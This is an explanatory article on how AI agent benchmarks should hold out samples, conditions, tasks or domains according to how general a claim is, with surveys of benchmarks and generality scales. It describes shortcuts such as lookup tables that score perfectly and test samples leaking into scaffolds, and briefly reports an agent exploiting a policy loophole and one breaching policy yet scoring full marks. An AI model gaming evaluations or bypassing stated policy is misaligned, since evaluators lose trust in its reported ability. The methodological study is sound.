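# Levels of generality in AI agent benchmarks and the held-out tests each level needs

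## Agents, benchmarks and held-out tests

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on its surroundings, such as finding and booking a flight or finding and fixing a fault in a program. Researchers and companies compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a set way of marking the results. The score is usually the share of problems solved, but people use it to support broader claims, which range, depending on the benchmark, from how well an agent books flights on a single airline's system to how well it uses the web in general. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) sorted such claims into four levels of generality and argued that a broader claim needs a test further removed from anything the developers could have prepared for.

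### What an agent consists of

Older textbooks define an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Kapoor and colleagues note that this definition includes thermostats. Current usage is narrower, and being an agent is a matter of degree. A system counts as more of an agent if its environment is complicated, if it pursues a goal without being told how to reach it, if it needs little supervision, and if it uses tools or makes plans.

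Nearly all the agents discussed here are built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, such a model cannot carry out a task such as making a booking. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, provides the prompts, the tools the model can call, any memory of earlier steps, and the control flow that feeds results back to the model until the job ends. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and harness together.

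The scaffold can affect a model's score a good deal. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, compared two scaffolds on one set of web problems and found that Anthropic's Claude models did better with the first while OpenAI's models did better with the second. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a smaller but cleaner experiment that tested three models with four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service problems. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 0.267, or four problems out of 15. But rerunning one model with the same scaffold moved the score by two problems, so some of that difference is noise.

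The environment is whatever the agent acts on. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which provides working copies of several websites for agents to use, gives the standard description. At any moment the environment is in some state *s*, which includes everything in the sites' databases. The agent sees only an observation *o*, such as the page open in the browser. It chooses an action *a*, such as a click, based on the instruction, the current observation and the history so far. A transition function *T* then determines the next state: *s*′ = *T*(*s*, *a*).

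### One problem from instruction to grading

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline with 300 flights and 2,000 reservations in its database, and gives a customer-service agent 50 problems to handle. A second language model plays the customer. In one problem, its instructions, hidden from the agent, are to play Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and if there are several options she wants the cheapest. She has three bags, wants no insurance, and hopes to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline takes only one, she will use the larger and put the rest on a particular credit card. The model must also not volunteer any information.

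The agent starts with the airline's written policy and a set of database tools. In the run that Yao and colleagues print, with GPT-4o as the model, the agent gets the customer's user ID and the outline of her trip, looks up her profile and searches for direct flights. There are two, at one and six in the morning, and she turns both down. A search for one-stop flights returns four itineraries through Atlanta. Two leave in the evening and cost $255 and $261. She takes the cheaper one and asks to use both her certificates. The policy allows only one per reservation, so the agent applies the $250 certificate, puts the remaining $5 on her card and calls the booking tool after she confirms.

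Grading depends mostly on the final database rather than the conversation, so an agent that announces a booking but never makes it gets a reward of 0. A program compares the final database with the one the correct booking would have produced. The reward is 1 if the two are identical and the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer had to receive, and 0 otherwise.

This is fast and doesn't depend on a marker's judgement, but it can err in both directions. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, in breach of the policy, and still score 1. Anthropic describes the reverse case, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in a later version of the benchmark because it found a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off.

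### Sample, task and domain

Booking Mia Li's trip is a *sample*, a single concrete problem. Booking flights is a *task*, a type of problem that includes hers. Using the web is a *domain*, a field of activity that includes booking flights, shopping, posting on forums and anything else people do in a browser. An agent that could do any job on a computer, including programming and data analysis, would have to work across several domains.

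Published work does not always use these terms in the same way. Anthropic defines a "task" as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, which is a sample in the sense above, and most benchmark papers do the same. "Domain" is more confusing because its meaning varies between benchmarks. In τ-bench it means a line of business, either airline or retail, and *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecoms. In WebArena it means a kind of website: online shops, discussion forums, sites for collaborative software development, and content management systems. All four belong to the single domain of web use, so a good score on WebArena's "four domains" is no evidence that an agent can do anything outside a browser. The domains in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* are closer to the broad sense: web navigation, software engineering, scientific research and customer service.

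### Why developers must not see the test

Machine learning has a long-standing rule that the final test data must not be used earlier in development. The *development set* is everything the model trained on, plus everything the developer tuned the scaffold on, whatever its label. The *held-out set* is test material that was used for neither. If a developer regularly runs the official test set to see whether a new prompt helped, that test set becomes part of the development set.

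The rule exists because of *overfitting*, which is improvement on the development set that does not carry over to other problems. Any finite set of problems contains accidental patterns as well as general ones, and a search for higher scores will pick up both. *EMHO* (2026), for example, describes an automatic procedure that rewrites the scaffolds of agents for navigation and for handling objects. In several runs, later rounds maintained or raised the score on the development set while the score on held-out problems levelled off or fell. The tuned scaffolds still beat the original one on held-out problems, so part of the gain did carry over.

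A developer can overfit to a benchmark without learning anything about its problems, just by trying many scaffolds and keeping the best. Suppose someone tries 20 scaffolds, each of which would solve half of all flight bookings in the long run, with successes and failures independent of one another. On *n* samples, each scaffold's score has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*). For *n* = 50, the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points, and the best of the 20 scores will be near 63% on average. For *n* = 5,000, it is about 0.7 points, and the best score will be near 51%. A developer who uses 50 samples to choose a scaffold and then reports its score on those same samples will therefore overstate its success rate by about 13 points on average.

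Agent benchmarks are near the bad end of that range, typically with a few hundred samples, according to Kapoor and colleagues. τ-bench has 50 airline samples and 115 retail samples, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has 89. WebArena has 812, but they were made by filling in blanks in 241 templates, so many closely resemble each other. Cost is one reason to keep benchmarks small. A language model tested on its own gives one response per question, but an agent may call the model hundreds of times per sample. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that running one agent once on SWE-bench, a set of more than 2,000 programming problems, could cost over $8,000 at the spending cap the agent's developers set.

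### The lookup table

A benchmark's small size matters more because developers can influence an agent in ways other than training it. The agent's scaffold is ordinary software, so a developer can write knowledge of the test directly into it. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a much more serious problem than test questions appearing in a model's training data. In the extreme case, they note, a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks.

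For τ-bench's airline tasks, such a table would need 50 rows. The row for user mia_li_3668 would hold one call to the booking tool, with the two flight numbers, the $250 certificate and the $5 charge already filled in. The program would look up the customer, make the call and leave the database in the correct state every time, without a language model or any other way to interpret English. If Mia Li wanted to travel on 21 May instead, the program would still book her for the 20th, and it could do nothing for a customer who wasn't in the table.

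A lookup table is easy to spot in an agent's code, but subtler shortcuts are harder to catch, such as a prompt containing a hint that helps with three of the 50 samples, or a tool that happens to return results in an order that scores well on the test. Kapoor and colleagues stress that developers can take such shortcuts without meaning to. They hold benchmark builders responsible for preventing them, because designing one test that blocks shortcuts is far easier than inspecting every agent for them.

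### Fresh samples and changed conditions

The lookup table's score drops to zero on requests from new customers at the same airline, because it has no rows for them. Statisticians call a test on such requests *in-distribution* because the new samples come from the same process as the old ones.

A scaffold can also have a subtler defect. Suppose its developer noticed that the airline accepts one certificate per reservation and wrote that limit into the code, so the agent no longer reads the policy on certificate limits. The scaffold will pass tests with any number of new customers, but it will fail once the airline starts accepting two certificates. Only a test under changed conditions, called an *out-of-distribution* test, can reveal the problem. The difference between the conditions in development and those in the test is a *distribution shift*. A shift that happens over time, as when an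 airline revises its rules or redesigns its website, is usually called *drift*.

Automatic tuning of scaffolds makes the distinction pressing because the search runs over programs. *Bad Genius* (2026) points out that such a search can find shortcuts that work across an entire benchmark, which a random split into tuning and held-out samples would not detect. It proposes leaving the released benchmark unchanged and adding transformed versions of the same problems to check whether the gain from tuning holds on them.

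One can then measure how far a gain transfers. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tuned a scaffold for four rounds on just three system optimisation problems, froze it, and tested it on other problems. The gain was largest on the original three. It persisted on held-out problems of the same family and with a different model, but there was no clear gain on unrelated families. Three problems is a very small tuning set, and a more varied one might have done better. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) instead draws each tuning batch from five benchmarks in different domains, then tests on held-out problems from each and on five further benchmarks not used in the first stage of tuning.

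### Two routes by which a test leaks

Test material can reach an agent through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Benchmarks are posted on public websites, and models are trained on text gathered there. A firm that builds an agent on someone else's model often cannot find out what the model's training data included.

Test samples can also leak through the scaffold. τ-bench's official code came with an agent whose prompt included a few worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues ran this agent on the airline problems for their leaderboard. They had spent about $1,000 before an automated analysis of the logs showed that the examples file contained samples from the test, and they threw out every result from that scaffold. There is no sign that anyone intended to cheat, and the researchers would not have found the error from the scores alone.

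A scaffold can overfit to a test even if it contains none of the test's text, because developers may choose between versions by their test scores. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, object that studies of automatic scaffold tuning report success on the same benchmarks they used to guide the tuning. They reran one such method on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. A single attempt with the original scaffold solved 67.6% of samples on average, and the tuned scaffold solved 69.7%. Making five attempts with the original scaffold and keeping one that passed the tests solved 82.0%. These results suggest that much of the apparent improvement in design came from repeated tries at known problems. Wang and colleagues also found that the tuned scaffolds transferred poorly to held-out samples.

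The scaffold and the weights need different defences. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tunes the scaffold on 50 of the 500 samples in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults reported in public Python projects, and keeps the other 450 for evaluation only. It uses the same model, GPT-5.4, before and after tuning, so any gain on the 450 comes from the scaffold. The split does not address contamination of the weights, because GPT-5.4's training data could already have included all 500 faults and their published repairs.

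## The four levels and the rule for held-out tests

A developer who tunes a scaffold on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified and tests it on the other 450 is testing it on new problems. But all 500 come from Python projects, so a good result doesn't show whether the tuned agent could repair a Java program. Kapoor and colleagues say that whether this gap matters depends on how general the agent should be. It matters to a company that wants an agent for all its programming, but not to one that writes only Python. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide what a score should show before they can decide what to hold out.

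### Four breadths of claim

The taxonomy first appeared in a 2024 preprint. The version Kapoor and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025 keeps the four levels and the rule, and changes only the accompanying survey of benchmarks.

A *distribution-specific* benchmark covers one task and does not account for distribution shift. The paper's example is a set of American grade-school maths problems. Its held-out set needs only in-distribution samples.

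A *task-specific* benchmark also covers one task, such as booking a flight, ordering from an online shop or resolving an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, but its score should still hold when conditions change. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that books flights today would not be much use if it broke when the website changed its layout. The held-out set therefore needs out-of-distribution samples. Designers cannot anticipate every shift, so Kapoor and colleagues ask them to identify the most likely ones for their task. Sometimes designers can also test the best agents on the real system. For example, the designers of WebShop, a simulated online shop, tried their agent on Amazon.

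A *domain-general* benchmark is meant to measure whether an agent can do any task in a domain, such as web browsing or tool use, so its designers have to hold out whole tasks. Ordinary machine learning seldom needs this. A spam filter only filters spam, so testing it on new emails is enough. But people give agents jobs that nobody listed in advance, often in a sentence or two of plain English.

A *general-purpose* benchmark (the paper's tables call it "fully general") covers several domains, and its held-out set should contain domains that developers have not prepared for. The paper's example is the same agent browsing the web and controlling a robot, with the emphasis on "same". That word matters because of a distinction Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) draw in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* between a framework that performs well in many fields if someone trains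 a model further for each one, and an agent that performs well in fields its training did not cover. A scaffold that works with both a web-trained model and a household-trained model is a general framework, but each resulting agent may be narrow. Kapoor and colleagues are not sure that anyone needs general-purpose benchmarks, since a collection of domain-general ones might serve better.

### From the claim to the held-out unit

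The more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. Kapoor and colleagues call this a core principle and support it with an example. If a domain-general benchmark has no held-out tasks, developers may take shortcuts that work only for the tasks in the benchmark. The rule also follows from the conditions a score must meet to support a claim.

Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a finished agent solves sample *x*, and let *P* be the population of samples that the claim covers, such as all flight bookings on one airline's website. The claim is about *Q*(*P*), the average of *q*(*x*) over *P*. The benchmark score is the share of *n* test samples that the agent solved. This score is an unbiased estimate of *Q*(*P*) if the test samples are random draws from *P* and nobody used them to build the agent. The development set fails the second condition,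 so every test needs new samples.

How new they must be depends on *P*. Any sample has four coordinates, *x* = (*d*, *t*, *c*, *i*), where *d* is the domain, *t* the task, *c* the conditions (the layout of the site, the airline's rules) and *i* the individual request. Each kind of claim fixes some coordinates and leaves the others free:

| Level | Fixed | Free | Broadest unit to hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
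| Distribution-specific | *d*, *t*, *c* | *i* | In-distribution samples |
| Task-specific | *d*, *t* | *c*, *i* | Out-of-distribution samples |
| Domain-general | *d* | *t*, *c*, *i* | Tasks |
| General-purpose | none | *d*, *t*, *c*, *i* | Domains |

A random draw from *P* takes a new value for each free coordinate. If a domain contains hundreds of tasks and the developer worked on five, a random task will almost certainly be one of the others. A test that resembles such draws must therefore consist mostly of tasks the developer never worked on. The same reasoning applies to conditions and domains, so the unit to hold out is the broadest one that the claim leaves free.

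An invented example shows how large the error can be when the units don't match. Suppose a domain has 50 equally common tasks, and an agent solves 90% of samples in the five tasks its developer practised and 30% in the other 45. Its success rate over the whole domain is (5 × 90 + 45 × 30) / 50 = 36%. A test on new samples of the five practised tasks will give about 90%, however many samples it uses. A test on held-out tasks will give about 30%, which is a little low because the domain also includes the practised tasks, but the gap shrinks as the number of tasks in the domain grows.

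The held-out test has to vary the narrower coordinates as well. If it doesn't vary *c*, an agent could do well on unseen tasks on familiar websites and still fail when one of those sites changes its layout. Kapoor and colleagues' table of the rule lists only the broadest unit, though they recommend new websites as well as new tasks for WebArena. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a strict split between training and test environments, not just between tasks, and ideally for different websites, task types and levels of difficulty in the held-out set.

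Psychologists faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies their reasoning to claims about GPT-4, describes a thought experiment that Coleman proposed in 1964 and Clark took up in 1973. An experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, takes a measurement on many participants, and finds that it is significantly higher for the nouns. A colleague picks other nouns and verbs and finds that it is significantly higher for the verbs. Both results may be right about the words used, but neither supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. More participants would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Adding samples to the five practised tasks in the example above repeats the mistake.

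Designers pick a benchmark's tasks, often because they are easy to build and grade, instead of drawing them at random from a domain. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) allows analysts of experiments with words or pictures to treat the stimuli as a sample without strictly random selection, provided the researcher could have chosen others. That is a good reason to treat a benchmark's tasks as a sample too, but it does not make the sample representative. If designers choose tasks for ease of grading, the score will describe performance on that kind of task.

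### One web agent through the four levels

A developer might build an agent to book flights on one airline's website and tune its scaffold on 200 practice bookings until nearly all of them work.

The distribution-specific claim is that the agent books flights on this site as it now stands. To test it, 200 requests from new customers are enough. They would expose a lookup table, but not a scaffold that chooses a seat by clicking a fixed position on the screen, because the seat map has not moved.

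That scaffold fails the task-specific test, in which the airline has redesigned the page or the customer wants to fly with another airline. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent trained only on Delta's website, which should also work on Frontier's, where the pricing, seat selection and payment steps differ. An agent that reads the labels on the page has a fair chance of doing so.

The agent may still be designed around booking flights. Suppose its scaffold starts every job by extracting an origin, a destination and a date from the request. This works for any airline but is useless for returning a pair of shoes or posting a question on a forum. Only held-out tasks reveal the problem, so the domain-general claim "this agent can use the web" requires them. The general-purpose claim requires a test outside the browser, such as repairing a program from a command line, which an agent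 that can only click, type and scroll could not attempt.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) covers the middle of this range. It trains a web agent on synthetic data from WebArena's six web applications, then tests it on the same sites with 381 WebArena problems that are absent from the training data and come from a separate group of human annotators. It also tests the agent on ServiceNow, a business platform unlike any of the training sites, where the jobs are different too. Success on ServiceNow would be better evidence of general web ability, but neither test covers tasks outside the web.

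The same paper applies the label "fully out-of-distribution" to both ServiceNow and MiniWoB, a collection of 125 types of simple web task. Both are new to the agent, but they test different things. The conclusions that a score on either one supports depend on which coordinates changed.

Any preparation for the new setting also changes the claim. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* distinguishes zero-shot transfer, where the agent meets a new environment with no further training, from few-shot adaptation, where it first receives *k* demonstrations from that environment. If the flight agent gets three worked examples of returning shoes, shoe returns are no longer a held-out task. Its score measures how well it does after three examples. That may be what a buyer wants to know, but it is a narrower claim than being able to do the job unprepared.

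### What 17 benchmarks held out

To see how often benchmarks follow the rule, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 17 for the preprint and 33 for the journal version. They took the benchmarks from three existing projects (AgentBench, AgentBoard and OpenDevin), a 2024 workshop on language-model agents, and their own reading. This is a reasonable selection of well-known benchmarks, but not a random sample. They assigned each benchmark a level, recorded what it held out, and gave it credit if what it held out matched its level.

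| Level | Appropriate held-out set, preprint (2024) | Appropriate held-out set, journal (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
| General-purpose | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| All | 5 of 17 | 8 of 33 |

Two of their choices affect these numbers. Many benchmark papers did not make clear how broad their claims were meant to be, so Kapoor and colleagues made a best guess from how each paper presented its benchmark. They also allowed for limited time and money by giving credit to designers who had only said they intended to create the right kind of held-out set.

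The five benchmarks that got credit in 2024 used different methods. Jericho, a set of text adventure games, was intended for training on one group of games and testing on another. WebShop tested agents on real shopping sites. PPNL, a path-planning benchmark, varied the grid size and the number of obstacles. ScienceWorld, which poses elementary science problems in a text environment, varied the objects, starting places and surroundings. Mind2Web, the only domain-general benchmark to qualify, held out two whole categories of web activity, Information and Service.

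Another five benchmarks had held-out sets too narrow for their claims. TravelPlanner, for instance, tested agents on new travel requests from the same distribution as the old ones, though supporting a task-specific claim required something like unfamiliar cities and budgets. GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, held out 300 questions, but it was unclear whether they were a different kind of question from the rest.

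According to the main text, the remaining seven benchmarks had no held-out set and no indication that one was planned. The appendix records no such plans for five of them, but it does record plans to add new tasks for τ-bench and *MINT* (2023), which tests how well models solve problems over several turns with tools and feedback. If a stated plan can earn credit, one might expect these two to have earned it, which would bring the domain-general row to 3 of 8 and the total to 7 of 17.

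There is a good case for leaving them out, because planning to add tasks is different from planning to withhold them. In the τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues release their code and invite others to write new tasks and domains for it. A new task is held out from agents finished before its release, but developers can tune later agents on it. Kapoor and colleagues seem to have applied the same standard to SWE-bench, which also got no credit. Its designers planned to add other programming languages "though not exclusively for the held-out set". Kapoor and colleagues do not explain the distinction, which affects the total, but even with credit for all three plans, only 8 of the 17 would pass.

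ScienceWorld's credit is open to challenge. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) points out that ScienceWorld's official test uses new problems from the same ten science topics that appear in training, just as the household benchmark ALFWorld uses new problems from the same six types of household task. Kapoor and colleagues denied ALFWorld credit for this reason. They gave ScienceWorld credit because they had classed it as a single task, for which a test only needs new conditions. If the ten topics count as separate tasks, ScienceWorld fails too, and the total drops to 4 of 17.

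*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* builds its own stricter test by training on the easy groups and holding out the hard ones. The held-out groups are therefore both harder and less familiar than the training groups, so a lower score could be due to either difference.

The larger survey also has small inconsistencies. Its appendix lists nine task-specific and 19 domain-general benchmarks, while its summary lists ten and 18. The appendix also describes in-distribution held-out samples for both distribution-specific benchmarks, while the summary lists only one as having them. These differences don't change the overall pattern. More than half of the 33 benchmarks are domain-general, and about one in six of those has held-out tasks. Seventeen of the 33, again including τ-bench and *MINT*, have no held-out set.

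### Why the duty falls on designers

Kapoor and colleagues want benchmark designers to be responsible for blocking shortcuts, both because it saves effort and because of the history of machine learning. They credit the field's rapid progress over the past half-century mainly to benchmarks that put all competitors on an equal footing. If each developer decided which shortcuts were fair, scores would no longer be comparable.

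It also makes sense because a shortcut isn't necessarily misconduct. STeP, an agent that did well on WebArena with hard-coded procedures, was built to handle a fixed list of known tasks. The leaderboard becomes misleading when a buyer reads it as evidence about other tasks.

To meet this duty, designers have to keep the held-out set secret, since developers could otherwise tune their agents to it. Designers also have to say which level they are aiming for, which many did not. No held-out set can stop a developer from using a sound score on a flight-booking benchmark to advertise an agent that "can use the web", so the developer has to remain responsible for that claim.

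### Uncertain borders and distances

The rule assumes that people can agree on the boundaries of tasks and domains. Mind2Web's classification depends on where those boundaries are drawn. Its designers describe its two held-out categories as domains, and Zhang and colleagues count 31 web "domains" in the benchmark, including travel and shopping. Kapoor and colleagues treat the whole web as one domain, so they record the same held-out material as tasks. Under the designers' definition, Mind2Web could count as a general-purpose benchmark with held-out domains, the only one in the survey to pass at that level.

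Programming benchmarks can also be classified in more than one way. Kapoor and colleagues class SWE-bench as task-specific, which makes a move from Python to another language a change of conditions within one task. They class PyBench as domain-general because it covers several categories of coding work, though all of it is in Python. Both decisions are defensible, but someone who considered Java and Python repairs different tasks would ask for a different held-out set.

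Zhang and colleagues find the same looseness across the research on agents. One group calls an agent general because it can handle objects in a range of indoor settings, another because its agent works both indoors and outdoors, and a third because its agent does many kinds of web task. They propose a shared hierarchy based on the North American Industry Classification System, a standard way of sorting economic activity, with tasks arranged under each industry. Developers would have to place their claims in this hierarchy, for example under web, travel and ticket booking, which would make the claims easier to compare. But tasks in different industries can require the same skills. Booking a flight and booking a dental appointment may involve almost the same web form.

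Even with agreed borders, there is no agreed unit for measuring difference. The four levels only give an order, which not everyone accepts. Zhang and colleagues rank generalisation from easiest to hardest as new wordings, new tasks in the same environment, new environments and new domains. They therefore place the move from American Airlines' website to Delta's above the move to a new task, while Kapoor and colleagues place it below. Either order could be right, depending on the case. An agent that already books flights on one site would probably find it easy to cancel a flight there, even though that is a new task, but could find it much harder to book on a site with an unfamiliar design.

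*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tries to measure the distance directly. It converts problems into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and trains language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster. It then tests them on sets of problems at increasing distances from that centre. Training raised scores on the nearest set, helped less as the distance grew, and lowered scores on the farthest set. So for these models, the measured distance was related to how much training helped on new problems.

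It would be less reliable for agents, because much of what can change is not in the text of the request. If the airline in τ-bench began to accept two travel certificates per booking, the wording and embedding of Mia Li's request would stay the same, but the correct booking would change.

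## Other scales of generality

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) graded breadth before Kapoor and colleagues did, and they cite it when they say that the right breadth for an agent depends on its purpose. Other researchers have proposed scales since then. The scales use similar terms, but some grade how many kinds of work a system can do, while others grade how well it handles work unlike anything it has seen. An agent can do very well on one kind of scale and badly on the other.

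### Distance from the familiar

François Chollet, then at Google, objected to judging AI by its skill at chosen tasks such as board games. He argued that developers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge into a program or by giving it more training data, and that neither makes the program better at anything else. His extreme example is a lookup table that treats any new situation like the nearest one it has stored. With unlimited practice data, the table could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would be slight and would never grow.

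Chollet therefore grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position doesn't generalise at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it. *Local generalisation* means handling new cases from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of known tasks. An image classifier trained on many pictures of cats and dogs does this when it labels a new one. *Broad generalisation* means handling a whole category of related tasks and environments, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. A domestic robot would show it by walking into a stranger's kitchen and making coffee. *Extreme generalisation* means handling entirely new tasks, in any domain within a wide scope, that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet knew of no examples except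 humans and possibly other intelligent species.

These degrees correspond roughly to the four levels. Distribution-specific benchmarks test local generalisation, and so do task-specific ones if the developer could anticipate the change in conditions. Broad generalisation resembles the domain-general claim, and extreme generalisation resembles the general-purpose claim. But the correspondence does not hold for benchmarks that cover many published tasks. Chollet says that adding more known tasks to a test of skill does not make it a different kind of test. By his reasoning, a benchmark with 50 published tasks in ten fields still measures local generalisation.

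### New to the system or new to its developer

Chollet also distinguishes two meanings of "new". *System-centric* generalisation is the ability to handle situations that the system has not met. *Developer-aware* generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met, so it requires a stricter test.

The difference is greatest for hand-written programs. They have no training data, so *S* is empty and every problem counts as new to the system. In the 1960s the researcher Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Chollet holds that in such cases the developer has solved the abstract form of the puzzle, and the program merely carries out the solution.

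The same thing can happen in an agent's scaffold. STeP, the web agent with hard-coded procedures, reaches a user's profile on WebArena's copy of Reddit by adding a fixed suffix to the web address. The developers had seen the WebArena problems that require this, even if STeP's language model never had.

Freshly generated problems don't necessarily test broader generalisation. CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two video-game benchmarks, test agents on levels they have not played, but Chollet classes this as local generalisation because the new levels come from a known distribution. He adds that developers have the program that generates the levels, so they can produce as many practice levels as they like.

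Chollet objects to benchmarks with many tasks because developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them. This suggests reading the developer-aware condition as excluding only tasks that developers could prepare for in this way. Taken literally, the condition would exclude almost everything, since any developer has heard of booking flights and repairing programs. The rule that Kapoor and colleagues propose is developer-aware in the narrower sense, because the development set includes whatever the developer tuned on.

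### Counting what a system can do

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI", aims to describe progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it takes to mean a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It rates each system on performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "No AI". At the lowest, "Emerging", a system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone.

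Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. If *p*(*t*) is performance on task *t* and *τ* is the required level, one simple way to write this is

*N*(*τ*) = the number of tasks *t* with *p*(*t*) ≥ *τ*.

How general a system is depends on the standard of performance it must meet. The 2023 version of ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but performed most other tasks only at the Emerging level, so Morris and colleagues rated it "Emerging AGI".

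Despite this definition, their table has only two columns for generality. "Narrow" covers a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "General" covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They consider learning essential because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. They don't specify which tasks to test or what share of them a general system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%. They also propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. A task added after the developer has finished a system would meet Chollet's stricter condition for that system, but not necessarily for later ones.

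With only two columns, systems as different as Siri, spelling checkers and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are all "Narrow". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an agent's impact requires knowing how general it is. They replace the split with five levels, plus a G.0 for systems that can do nothing in any domain. An agent at G.1, such as the Go program AlphaGo, has mastered one task and cannot transfer that skill even to closely related domains. G.2 covers a family of similar tasks, such as board games, and G.3 covers several domains that call on different abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones. G.4 requires success in the majority of human cognitive domains, and G.5 in all of them.

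*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had made a smaller fix by adding a "Broad" column between "Narrow" and "General" for diverse and complex tasks across several domains.

The five levels are more informative than two columns, but they also have gaps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not say what success rate counts as mastery, and G.4 needs an agreed list of domains before anyone can identify a majority. Transfer appears only in the definition of G.1. From G.2 upwards, the definitions describe what an agent can do, regardless of whether its developer prepared it for each domain. The definitions also cover only cognitive work, so an agent could reach G.5 without being able to control a robot, which is half of Kapoor and colleagues' example of a general-purpose test.

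Performance and generality are easy to mix up. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, presents the five performance levels of Morris and colleagues as "gradations of generality", although it also reports the split between narrow and general. On that reading, a chess program that rose from the 90th percentile of players to the 99th would become more general, even though it still only played chess.

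Google DeepMind has since proposed describing a system more by a profile of its abilities than by a single level. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Morris, divide cognition into ten faculties, among them memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. They would test a system on each faculty with private, held-out tasks and report what share of a human sample it outperforms. The sample would represent adults with at least a secondary education, whereas Morris and colleagues' earlier work compared systems with people skilled at the task. So far this is a plan, illustrated with hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that several faculties lack good tests. Learning is one of these, and it matters most for distinguishing an agent that can take on a new job from one that has practised it.

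These differences reflect a disagreement about whether an agent's history matters. Morris and colleagues want to define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it. Chollet thinks a system's skill is uninformative unless one also knows how much built-in knowledge and training went into it. The two positions are more similar when the tasks include learning a new skill, as Morris and colleagues recommend, but such a test only works if the skill is new to the system.

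### Several directions instead of one ladder

Zhang and colleagues assess agents along four dimensions. An agent generalises across *instructions* if it understands both "book a flight to San Francisco" and "I gotta get my butt to the Bay Area". It generalises across *tasks* if, having learned to shop online, it can also look up information on the web. It generalises across *environments* if it can do the same tasks on WebArena's simulated sites and on the live sites of Mind2Web. It generalises across *domains* if it can apply skills learned in online shopping to hotel bookings and travel refunds. Zhang and colleagues use "domain" more narrowly than Kapoor and colleagues do.

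These dimensions match the four coordinates of a sample: the request *i*, the task *t*, the conditions *c* and the domain *d*. If each coordinate can be familiar or new, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The four levels use only four of them, because each level varies everything the previous one varied plus one more coordinate. Unlike the levels, the survey's dimensions can describe a test that presents a new task under familiar conditions. Zhang and colleagues still keep some ordering, since they also rank the dimensions by difficulty.

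One proposal arranges domains and tasks in a hierarchy and defines an agent's generality as the region where it performs consistently well. One agent is more general than another if its region contains the other's, but often neither region contains the other. Suppose one household robot can handle objects indoors and outdoors, while another can handle objects and find its way around, but only indoors. Neither robot is more general under this definition, whereas a ladder of levels would require ranking one above the other or treating them as equal.

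Their definition of "new" is looser than Chollet's. They focus mainly on situations missing from an agent's *fine-tuning* data, the examples used to train an existing language model further for particular work. They don't account for what was in the model's original training data or what the developer wrote into the scaffold.

### Twelve familiar domains and no new one

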